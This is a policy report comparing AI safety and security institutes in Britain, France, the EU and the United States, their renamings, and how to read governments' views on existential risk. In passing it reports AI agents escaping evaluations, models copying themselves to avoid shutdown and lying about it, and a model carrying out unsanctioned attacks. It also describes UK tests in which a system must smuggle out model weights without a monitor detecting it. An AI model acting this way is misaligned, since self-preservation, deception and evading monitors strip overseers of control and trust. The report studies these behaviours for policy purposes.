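France cannot give INESIA the AI Office's powers because, as the law firm Freshfields explains, only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they are responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on another developer's model, and they enforce the rules on labelling deepfakes and the ban on harmful manipulation for those systems. These authorities need technical help, which INESIA's members can provide.

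National security is probably the more important reason for a French institute. The Centre for Future Generations notes in its *Enforcement Spotlight* (2026) that the Act leaves military and national-security AI largely unregulated. The Commission therefore cannot use the Act to decide which AI systems the French armed forces may safely use, and it is not responsible for protecting French government networks from attackers who use AI. It makes sense for the defence secretariat to help direct a body that does this kind of work.

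Britain has no law like the AI Act, so its government depends on what its institute can negotiate with companies. France can rely on the Commission to compel companies, but French testers do not automatically share the Commission's access. Researchers at Inria or LNE could perhaps apply to become outside experts for the Commission, if they had no conflicting ties to developers.

Germany's new institute also relies on existing agencies, which fits the idea that the AI Act reduces the need for a large national body. But two countries are weak evidence, and both already had capable agencies. A government that wanted to save money might have made the same choice.

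### What each could do about a dangerous model

Suppose an American company developed the model from the earlier example, which can break into a power grid's control systems. The EU AI Office and INESIA would have quite different options.

| Action | EU AI Office | INESIA |
|---|---|---|
| Get access before release | Can demand it, if the Act covers the model | Has to ask the company |
| Test the model | Safety unit or outside experts | Staff of the four members |
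| Protect the French grid | Outside its role | ANSSI can warn operators and help them fix weaknesses |
| Keep the model off the EU market | Yes, if the developer appears to have broken the Act | No |
| Fine the company | Yes | No |
| Stop a release in the United States | No | No |

The last row matters for a cyberattack because if the Commission blocked the model in Europe and the company released it in the United States, attackers there could still use it against a French power station. The block would protect Europeans against misuse by customers in the EU, but it would not fix the weaknesses in the grid. In that case, ANSSI's work would do more to protect France than the Commission's order.

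The two bodies could also help each other. If French testers discovered the danger first, they could alert the AI Office, which could then demand full access to the model. But the French defence secretariat might not want to hand over findings that reveal how an attacker could shut down a power station, because a company facing a fine has a right to see the Commission's evidence. The Commission can, however, redact documents or limit who sees them.

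### Should the same body test and enforce?

The best argument for combining testing and regulation is that voluntary access can fail when a government most needs it, as it did when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. The AI Office could have demanded access if the Act covered the model. A regulator can also act on what its testers find.

Experts disagree about how much the EU's powers will achieve. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the powers are adequate but that the Office needs more political backing, money and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is more doubtful, because a company can say it has shut down the model in question and switched to another. He wants regulators to make clear which precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access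 until the company has solved the safety problems.

The main argument for keeping testing separate from enforcement is that companies might otherwise become less open. A developer that expects its answers to appear in a case against it will probably have lawyers write them. The evidence from Europe is ambiguous so far. OpenAI did not submit the required report about the RubyGems incident, but in May 2026 the Commission could not yet fine a company for this. The episode might mean that legal duties make companies secretive, or only that duties without penalties are easy to ignore. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not enforce the rules on models. But ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so Anthropic could hardly have expected to keep information from the regulator.

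Enforcement also brings political pressure. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat action against American developers as an attack on US commercial interests. Europeans also disagree about the Office's priorities. Axel Voss, a German member, hopes the Office will follow the priorities of the EU's platform regulators and not waste its energy on "niche concerns". Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns it against devoting its enforcement resources only to cyberattacks and loss of control. If testers work for the enforcers, disputes like these may determine which risks they study. A separate institute could investigate a risk before anyone knew whether it involved a breach of the rules.

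The power to demand access to a model seems more useful when a regulator holds it, but the people who test the model need not work for the regulator. Under the Commission's rules, outside experts can examine a model using access that the Commission has compelled the company to give, and officials then decide what to do about the results. Such experts are hard to find because public authorities compete with AI companies for the same people, and those who know the most advanced models best may have worked with the developers too recently to count as independent.

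## Safety, security or standards: what changed when institutes were renamed

In 2025 the British and American governments both took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names, and in December the International Network did the same. None of the three bodies gained or lost any power over developers, but they may now study a different range of risks, and for different reasons.

### What the three words cover

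"Safety" is the broadest of the three words. An AI safety institute can study any serious harm from AI, intended or not. "Security" usually means protecting a country and its people from attack or crime. A model that helps a criminal break into a bank is a problem for both kinds of institute. A recruitment model that prefers men may be unlawful, but bias falls outside "security" because it isn't an attack.

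Loss of control is hard to classify as a safety or security problem. If security means protection from hostile people, an AI agent that escapes by itself is a safety problem, like a car whose brakes fail. But the escaped agent is also a security problem if security means protecting the country from anything that could do it grave damage.

| Example | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps a criminal break into a bank | Yes | Yes |
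| A model gives a novice a recipe for a nerve agent | Yes | Yes |
| A medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose | Yes | No |
| A recruitment model prefers men | Usually | No |
| An agent escapes its developer's control | Yes | Depends on the government |

The table omits "standards" because the word describes a kind of work, not a set of risks. A standard is an agreed way of doing or measuring something, and experts can write one for detecting bias or for testing knowledge of weapons. Readers have to check a standards body's list of tasks to find out which risks it covers.

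### The UK institute, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess frontier AI.

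Ten days later Kyle explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations". Other programmes in the department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias and discrimination by AI systems. Kyle also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. The British government thus treated loss of control as a security issue from the start.

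In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's launch in 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government promised work on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control. Kyle's claim is more plausible if he meant the work staff had mostly done. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start, and in 2024 researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute already complained that tests of AI models covered bias poorly. Bias seems to have been an official aim that never became a large part of the testing.

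The announcement's mention of freedom of speech is odd, since policing speech had never been the institute's job. The most likely explanation is that ministers had an American audience in mind. On the day of Kyle's announcement, at the same conference, US Vice President JD Vance accused European governments of retreating from free speech. Kyle's statement to Parliament also praised American companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously". This evidence is circumstantial, and the government did not give this reason.

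Critics paid more attention to the defence connection. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to the military uses of frontier AI. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating the risks of such uses, such as an adversary extracting sensitive training data from a model. But she worried that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The press release gave her some grounds for concern, because it also announced an economic growth agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. A different government unit negotiated that agreement, but Kyle was the minister responsible for both the unit and the institute.

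### Did the British institute's work change?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", which is more reasonably read as meaning that its existing programmes would continue. The statement was not literally true, because the same press release announced a new team. Kyle also told Onwurah that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were openly available.

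The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, lists six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science (scientific abilities that could also help somebody build a weapon)
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

The list includes criminal misuse but not bias, and the agenda describes how the institute tests for such misuse. Staff wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded the requests many times, gave them to a variety of models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test is limited to text and single requests, and it measures whether a model will help a criminal, not how good the help would be.

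The autonomous systems team's work shows how much the word "security" can include. The team studies whether models can get around developers' controls and whether they tend to take severely harmful actions, such as "attempting to permanently circumvent human control". That is very close to the existential risk that Sunak's government described in 2023. The team has borrowed failure-analysis methods from the nuclear and aviation industries and built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without being detected by another model.

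Two of the six areas stretch the meaning of "security" further, since neither requires an attacker. Human influence covers manipulation and persuasion, and societal resilience covers the risks that arise as AI spreads through the economy. The agenda states its criterion for choosing risks in two slightly different ways. In one place a risk must threaten either severe and widespread harm or national security, and in the other it must threaten both. Some of the work on societal resilience would probably meet only the looser version.

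The institute's grants and publications also suggest that it has not given up on safety in the broad sense. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend, with Canada's institute among the backers. Its published results from 2026 include the tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks, and in November it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

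Kyle's promise mostly held, as far as outsiders can tell, but they cannot check all of it because the institute keeps its methods for dual-use science secret. The clearest loss is in work on bias. The department still works on it, but the programmes Kyle named support new tools and responsible adoption, and neither seems to involve testing unreleased models. It is therefore not obvious which British official would find out if a new model discriminated in a way that only testing before release could reveal.

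### The US centre, June 2025

The American government nearly kept the word "safety" in its institute's name. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Two days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that people wanted somewhere to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that the government would not regulate models. On 3 June he announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

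The original institute's three goals were all about safety. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 statement, the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. The renamed centre would still test models for dangerous abilities and work on voluntary standards. But it would also study the state of international AI competition, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and help ensure "US dominance" of international AI standards. The old mandate also included international work, but its purpose was to coordinate on safety.

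The centre's focus on "demonstrable risks" also dates from this statement. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons are only examples, so the centre could add loss of control, but the requirement that a risk be "demonstrable" is harder to meet. In June 2025 an official could easily have said that nobody had demonstrated an AI system escaping its developer's control. That claim would be much harder to defend after the incidents of summer 2026, at least for loss of control in the weaker sense. Human extinction could not be demonstrated in time for testing to help prevent it.

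Lutnick's official reason was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said such standards would no longer limit innovators, but promised that their systems would remain secure by national security standards. Paulo Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. A month later he described the renaming as a move away from reducing long-term risks and towards speed and global competitiveness. By contrast, in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) took a position between the two, expecting more attention to commercial AI's potential alongside continued testing for safety and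 vulnerabilities.

### What the US centre does now

The centre's testing supports the case for continuity, because the original safety institute could have commissioned the same study. The centre's research agreement with the company Scale AI dates from February 2025, before the renaming, and produced its first benchmark in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this.

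The centre has also continued to work with outside partners. NIST lists joint work with the UK institute, a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and an arrangement to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. Through this work and its agreements with five leading developers, the centre does more than promote American business.

Its tests of foreign models better fit Carvao's view. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the centre did not need the developers' consent. Such tests can help with safety, because a dangerous open-weight model is very hard to withdraw. But the centre's instructions also tie them to competition with China. Britain also tests models from any country, but Kyle justified this by saying that a security risk is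 the same "no matter where it comes from".

The centre has stopped releasing its reports on how particular models perform, but according to NIST it has issued at least two guidance documents since autumn 2026. One, a draft open for comment until February 2027, is about measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not do alone. The other covers how to prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, so the second document suggests that the centre has begun to deal with loss of control, although that is still not among its official tasks.

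The government has not given the centre a leading role in its new security procedures. President Trump's order of June 2026 on models with advanced cyber abilities does not name the centre. It puts the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse, with help from the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, to find and fix software vulnerabilities. In September Trump asked AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact, but according to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will monitor what they do.

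The centre has also had trouble keeping leaders. The government appointed a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported. Since then, the head of NIST has run both NIST and the centre. Neither this turnover nor the White House's closer supervision changed the centre's official tasks, but both may have more effect on what it can do than the 2025 renaming did.

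### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, mainly because the federal government adopted a new term for AI. On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). This became the preferred term in federal documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title a day later.

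The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The six tasks on its NIST page are worded almost exactly as they were in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable change is that "NIST staff" replaces the name of a particular laboratory. Existing laws did not change, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

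Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the order applies the term "superintelligence" to existing AI, and that some experts called it "more aspirational than accurate". Researchers normally reserve the term for the hypothetical kind of AI that most worries people who fear extinction. The centre's name alone therefore does not show that the United States has put existential risk at the heart of its work.

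The term "super intelligence" has not so far changed the centre's mandate, but it may well affect how Americans talk about AI. Jason Blazakis argues in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the term matters because it draws the president into a debate about whether AI will lead to utopia or disaster. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That definition could eventually matter if Congress wrote it into law.

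### The International Network, December 2025

The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) was about safety throughout. It described the Network's members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety, help people understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions. They would start with research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development in the science of AI safety.

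When the members met in San Diego a year later, they chose a name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The UK government now described the Network's purpose as building shared ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do. The description no longer included suggesting solutions or the explicit aim of reducing harm. Instead, the government argued that public trust helps AI to spread and businesses to grow. Officially, the name changed because of the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but this doesn't explain why "safety" was removed. The news service MLex put the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

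A simpler explanation for the Network's new name is that by December 2025 two of its most important members, Britain and the United States, no longer called their own bodies safety institutes. Britain had chosen "security" and the United States "standards", and both could accept "measurement". The name also suited members such as the EU AI Office, which had never been a safety institute in the usual sense.

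The change affected the Network's stated purpose more than its work. The Network kept the same ten members, and its first guidance document under the new name covered evaluation methods, which the founding statement had already promised under testing and guidance. It had never had powers or binding goals, so the change removed none. But a common method for measuring a model's abilities can help a government prevent harm or promote its own companies' products, and the new description makes it less clear which of these the members intend.

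### When a new name signals a new mandate

The best way to judge a renaming is to compare the lists of tasks before and after it. The American centre's list changed a great deal with the June 2025 renaming but hardly at all with the one in autumn 2026. The 2025 renaming therefore came with a new mandate, even though much of the testing continued. Carvao was right about the centre's purpose, and Americans for Responsible Innovation was right about a good part of its daily work.

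When Britain's institute was renamed, it gained a crime team and officially stopped working on bias, but it kept most of its programmes, including those on loss of control. The new name probably did more to reassure people who associated "safety" with policing speech than to redirect the institute's researchers. The Network's new name also seems mainly political, since it let governments with different aims keep working together.

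A minister's choice of words is weak evidence of how seriously a government takes existential risk. The British institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept studying whether AI could permanently escape human control. The American centre now has "Super Intelligence" in its name but no official task related to that possibility.

The American institute may be renamed again. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, twice what Congress provided in 2026, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. If the bill passed, the legal footing would matter more than the word "security". Lutnick had been able to remake the institute with an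 announcement, but a future commerce secretary could not abolish tasks that Congress had written into law.

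## How to tell what a government thinks about existential risk

A government's stance on existential risk is the view reflected in its statements, spending, institutions and laws taken together. This may differ from the prime minister's private beliefs, because ministers also have to agree a budget and win votes in parliament. Any description of it needs a date, because an election or an accident can change the government's stance within months.

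### Four positions

Governments have taken four main positions on existential risk from AI: that the risk is real and urgent, that it is possible but a low priority, that it is speculative and distracts from present harms, and that it is a matter for security agencies. The last position is about who should deal with the risk, not how large it is, so a government can combine it with any of the others.

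The case for urgency is that nobody can learn from a mistake that ends in extinction, so governments have to act before the evidence is complete. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that he pointed to AI agents that had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Even a small probability of extinction would justify a lot of effort. If Britain's 69 million people faced a one in 1,000 chance of extinction over the next decade, the expected number of deaths would be 69,000, compared with about 16,000 deaths on British roads over the same period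 at the current rate.

The trouble with this calculation is that nobody knows the probability. If it is one in a million, the expected number of deaths falls to 69, and road safety looks like a much better use of public money. The incidents of summer 2026 are a reason to raise the estimate, but an agent that escapes from a test is a long way from a permanent loss of human control, and the incidents do not tell a finance ministry which number to use. (Expected deaths also leave out the future generations who would never be born, which for some people is the main reason to worry about extinction.)

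A government can accept that the risk exists and still give it low priority. Hospitals and crime need attention now, and tests that ministers introduce for ordinary reasons may give some warning if the larger danger grows. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, came close to this position in January 2025, when he complained that fear of a small risk too often makes people miss a massive opportunity. But waiting for a warning only works if the government can respond in time. The EU began drafting its AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce the rules on the most capable models until August 2026, and a government that takes about five years to act would have little use for a warning two years before a disaster.

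Others think talk of extinction is itself harmful. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, has said that concern about existential risk drowned out many other concerns, and that much of the rhetoric doesn't translate into anything policymakers can do now. In London on the opening day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether it was not "existential for him" when an elderly man lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The main objection to this position is that it combines two claims, that existential risk is speculative and that discussing it distracts from other harms, and the first can be true without the second. Some remedies also address both kinds of risk. A government that requires independent testing before release can have the testers look for both racial bias and attempts to evade control.

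Treating AI as a security problem is attractive because security agencies already have staff with clearance, can act within hours, and know about weapons and hostile states. It also lets governments cooperate without agreeing about the risk of extinction. France told the Security Council that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which was enough to bring the subject within the Council's remit, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But security agencies are used to looking for an enemy, and there may not be one behind an AI system that escapes from its developer. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest with rival states also has a reason to build more powerful systems faster, which is the opposite of what people who fear loss of control want.

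### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about various risks.

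Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they had read. An experiment of this size should have detected any large effect of such headlines in distracting the public from immediate harms.

The experiments are weaker evidence about governments than about individuals. A person can worry about two things at once, but a minister who uses an hour of a summit to discuss loss of control cannot use that hour to discuss discrimination. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they cannot rule out an effect that builds up over years of news coverage.

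The British institute is the closest thing to a test of the distraction claim inside a government, and it doesn't support the claim very well either. The institute stopped working on bias in 2025, when ministers were talking less about extinction than in 2023, and the new team they announced at the same time works on crime. Concern about security seems to have displaced the work on bias more than concern about existential risk did.

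### Four kinds of sign

A government's statements are the easiest evidence to find, but they take the least effort to produce. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of potential "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. The United States, China, India and France all signed, but their policies have had little in common since. Speakers also tailor their words to their audience and use the same word to mean different things. In September 2026 the UN secretary-general counted inequality among "three existential threats", along with climate change and AI that escapes control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But inequality is not a risk of extinction in any ordinary sense. Counting mentions of AI is no more reliable. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five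 four years earlier, but many of the speakers were concerned about access to the technology.

Translation can also obscure a government's views. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the translator of a Chinese speech chooses which word English readers see.

A government's spending is usually better evidence of its views than its statements, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. But research on keeping AI systems under control also makes them more reliable, and therefore easier to sell, so a government may pay for it without being concerned about extinction. The amounts also need to be compared with other AI investments. Britain's £15 million Alignment Project is generous for a young field of research, but it is about a hundredth of the value of the public computing facilities to which the UK institute has priority access.

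The tasks the current government has added to or removed from an AI safety institute are better evidence of its views on existential risk than the institute's existence. A new government may keep an institute without sharing the beliefs that led its predecessor to create it, because closing it would be embarrassing or because the staff are useful for something else.

Laws should be the most reliable sign of what a government thinks, because they bind companies and are hard to reverse, but they are slow to pass and usually compromises. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added them during negotiations, so the final Act is imperfect evidence of what the Commission thought. Governments also use old laws for new purposes, as the US Commerce Department did when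 it restricted two Anthropic models under export control law in June 2026. A government without an AI law may lack the majority to pass one, or may think it is too early to write one.

A government's statements and actions deserve more weight when they require some sacrifice, especially when they conflict with its other interests. A country with no frontier AI company loses little by demanding strict tests for frontier models. The same demand from Washington would be much stronger evidence of concern, since most of the companies that would have to pass the tests are American.

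### Two hard cases

In 2025, Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute but funded research on loss of control. The new name suggested that the government had lost interest in the largest risks, but its spending suggested otherwise. The Alignment Project, which funds this research, began five months after the renaming, so the spending was not just left over from Sunak's government.

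That still doesn't prove that ministers feared extinction. They might have thought loss of control was unlikely but cheap to study, or worried about smaller failures, such as an agent that damages a bank's records. The research itself is one way to tell. Testing whether a model can follow instructions is useful for almost any purpose. But the UK institute's tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet and permanently evade human control are harder to explain unless somebody in government takes that possibility seriously. This suggests that the British government regarded severe loss of control as possible and worth some money, and preferred to call it a security problem.

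Conversely, a government may sign warnings but fund no work on the risks. It may still be sincere, because a poor country may have no realistic way to study frontier AI. Its government cannot test a model without the computers to run it, and it would have to compete for researchers with companies that pay them millions. Signing may then be a way to ask for help. The international call of September 2026, for example, demanded that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

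A better test for a government with little money is whether it does the things it can afford. It could vote for inspections at the UN, require companies to report incidents on its territory, or send an official to the International Network's meetings. If it does none of these over several years, its signature on a summit declaration shows little more than a wish to be seen taking part. The test is stricter for a rich country that hasn't funded research, because it could have.

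### Britain under Sunak and Starmer

Rishi Sunak gave his fullest statement on existential risk on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. He repeated a warning by AI researchers and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he said that people did not need to lose sleep over it right now, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. His government's £100 million for the taskforce was much more than other governments were spending on such work at the time.

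Sunak's statements, spending and laws thus suggest different levels of concern about the risk. He treated it as urgent when deciding what to study, but gave it lower priority when deciding what to forbid. This was consistent with his argument that a government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand.

Starmer, who took office in July 2024, was at first more willing to legislate. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, his government promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models. By January 2025 he was saying that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it, and in August 2026 the AI minister was still defending voluntary testing. Starmer's government spoke more about growth and security and less about extinction, but it kept the institute and expanded the research on control.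 It best fits the security position, combined with a belief that the largest risks are possible but not pressing.

Britain's language had changed again by September 2026, under Andy Burnham. The foreign secretary, Miliband, told the Security Council that countries would only get AI's great benefits with regulatory measures in place, as Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In November, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. This was stronger language than Starmer's, but Britain still had no law to match.

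### France

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, organised the Paris summit of February 2025. Shortly before it, she said of loss of control of AI, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought the Bletchley summit had taken place at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT, in "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that the world had since moved on to AI's more tangible effects.

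Bouverot's first statement was too strong even when she made it. Two months earlier, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had reported that leading models, in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown, tried to copy themselves to a new server. Some lied about it when the researchers asked. Bouverot could fairly have said that nobody had seen this outside an experiment, and that experts disagreed about what the experiment meant. She did say that France wanted to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed.

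Her remarks are closest to the view that existential risk is speculative, although she spoke of "broadening the conversation" and did not accuse anybody of causing harm by raising the subject. She was also an envoy with a summit to promote, and France's institutions suggest a slightly different view. The government had just launched INESIA and put the defence secretariat in joint charge of it. So in early 2025 France publicly dismissed the most extreme risk but treated nearer dangers as a security matter.

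By September 2026, French ministers sounded quite different. France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, said that AI's capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks, according to Shang and Tan. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN.

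The simplest explanation is that the evidence had changed. Bouverot had said there was no evidence "today", and 19 months later AI agents had escaped from tests at several companies. France may also have wanted the prestige of leading a global discussion. These explanations are hard to separate because a speech to the Council is consistent with both.

### The European Commission, the United States, China and India

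Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read the same warning about extinction to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, six weeks before Sunak repeated it. The Code of Practice that the Commission later endorsed is consistent with that warning, because it covers loss of control. The Commission's spending is the weakest sign of its concern, since the AI Office's safety unit is small. Even so, its words and legal duties are more consistent with each other than those of any of the national governments here. The Commission has consistently treated the risk as real, and its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it has considered the risk more urgent since the summer of 2026.

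The American position changed with the presidency. On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and his order defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. But in its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the Trump administration told DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, so speeches alone don't show the administration's full position.

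American officials continued to speak against international rules in 2026. On 25 June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. But earlier that month Trump had asked companies to join a voluntary safety pact, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. The American stance is therefore mainly the security position. The administration acts against particular dangers, sometimes forcefully, but rejects any international body that might limit American companies.

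China's official documents give more weight to loss of control than many Western readers would expect. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2024, includes a scenario in which AI systems acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. At the Security Council in September 2026, Ambassador Fu Cong called for equal weight on development and *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Unlike the United States, China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks fairly little by taking this position, since it has a veto in the Security Council and American companies have the most capable models. China seems to regard the risk of losing control as possible and to want the state to manage it, but outsiders can see too little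 of its spending to say how high a priority this is.

India's stance on existential risk has been closest to low priority. At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and replied that only humans hold the key to their shared future. In March 2024 his government told companies to get permission before releasing certain AI models, then quickly withdrew the requirement when the industry objected. The order was mostly about bias and election integrity, so it is weak evidence of concern about frontier AI. India's institute has a similar focus.

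### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement on frontier AI. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It makes three demands:

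- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

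The call says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" but does not mention extinction, so a leader who feared only cyberattacks could have signed it.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). One of them, von der Leyen, signed for the Commission. Her signature did not commit the EU's member states, but the leaders of Germany, Spain, Ireland and several others signed for themselves. Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa also joined, as did the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host the 2028 AI summit. Switzerland, the 2027 host, was not on the list.

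France, the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India were not among the first countries to join the Dutch government's call on frontier AI control. By the next day, 21 countries had joined, but none of those five had, and neither had Japan, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The call remained open for others to join.

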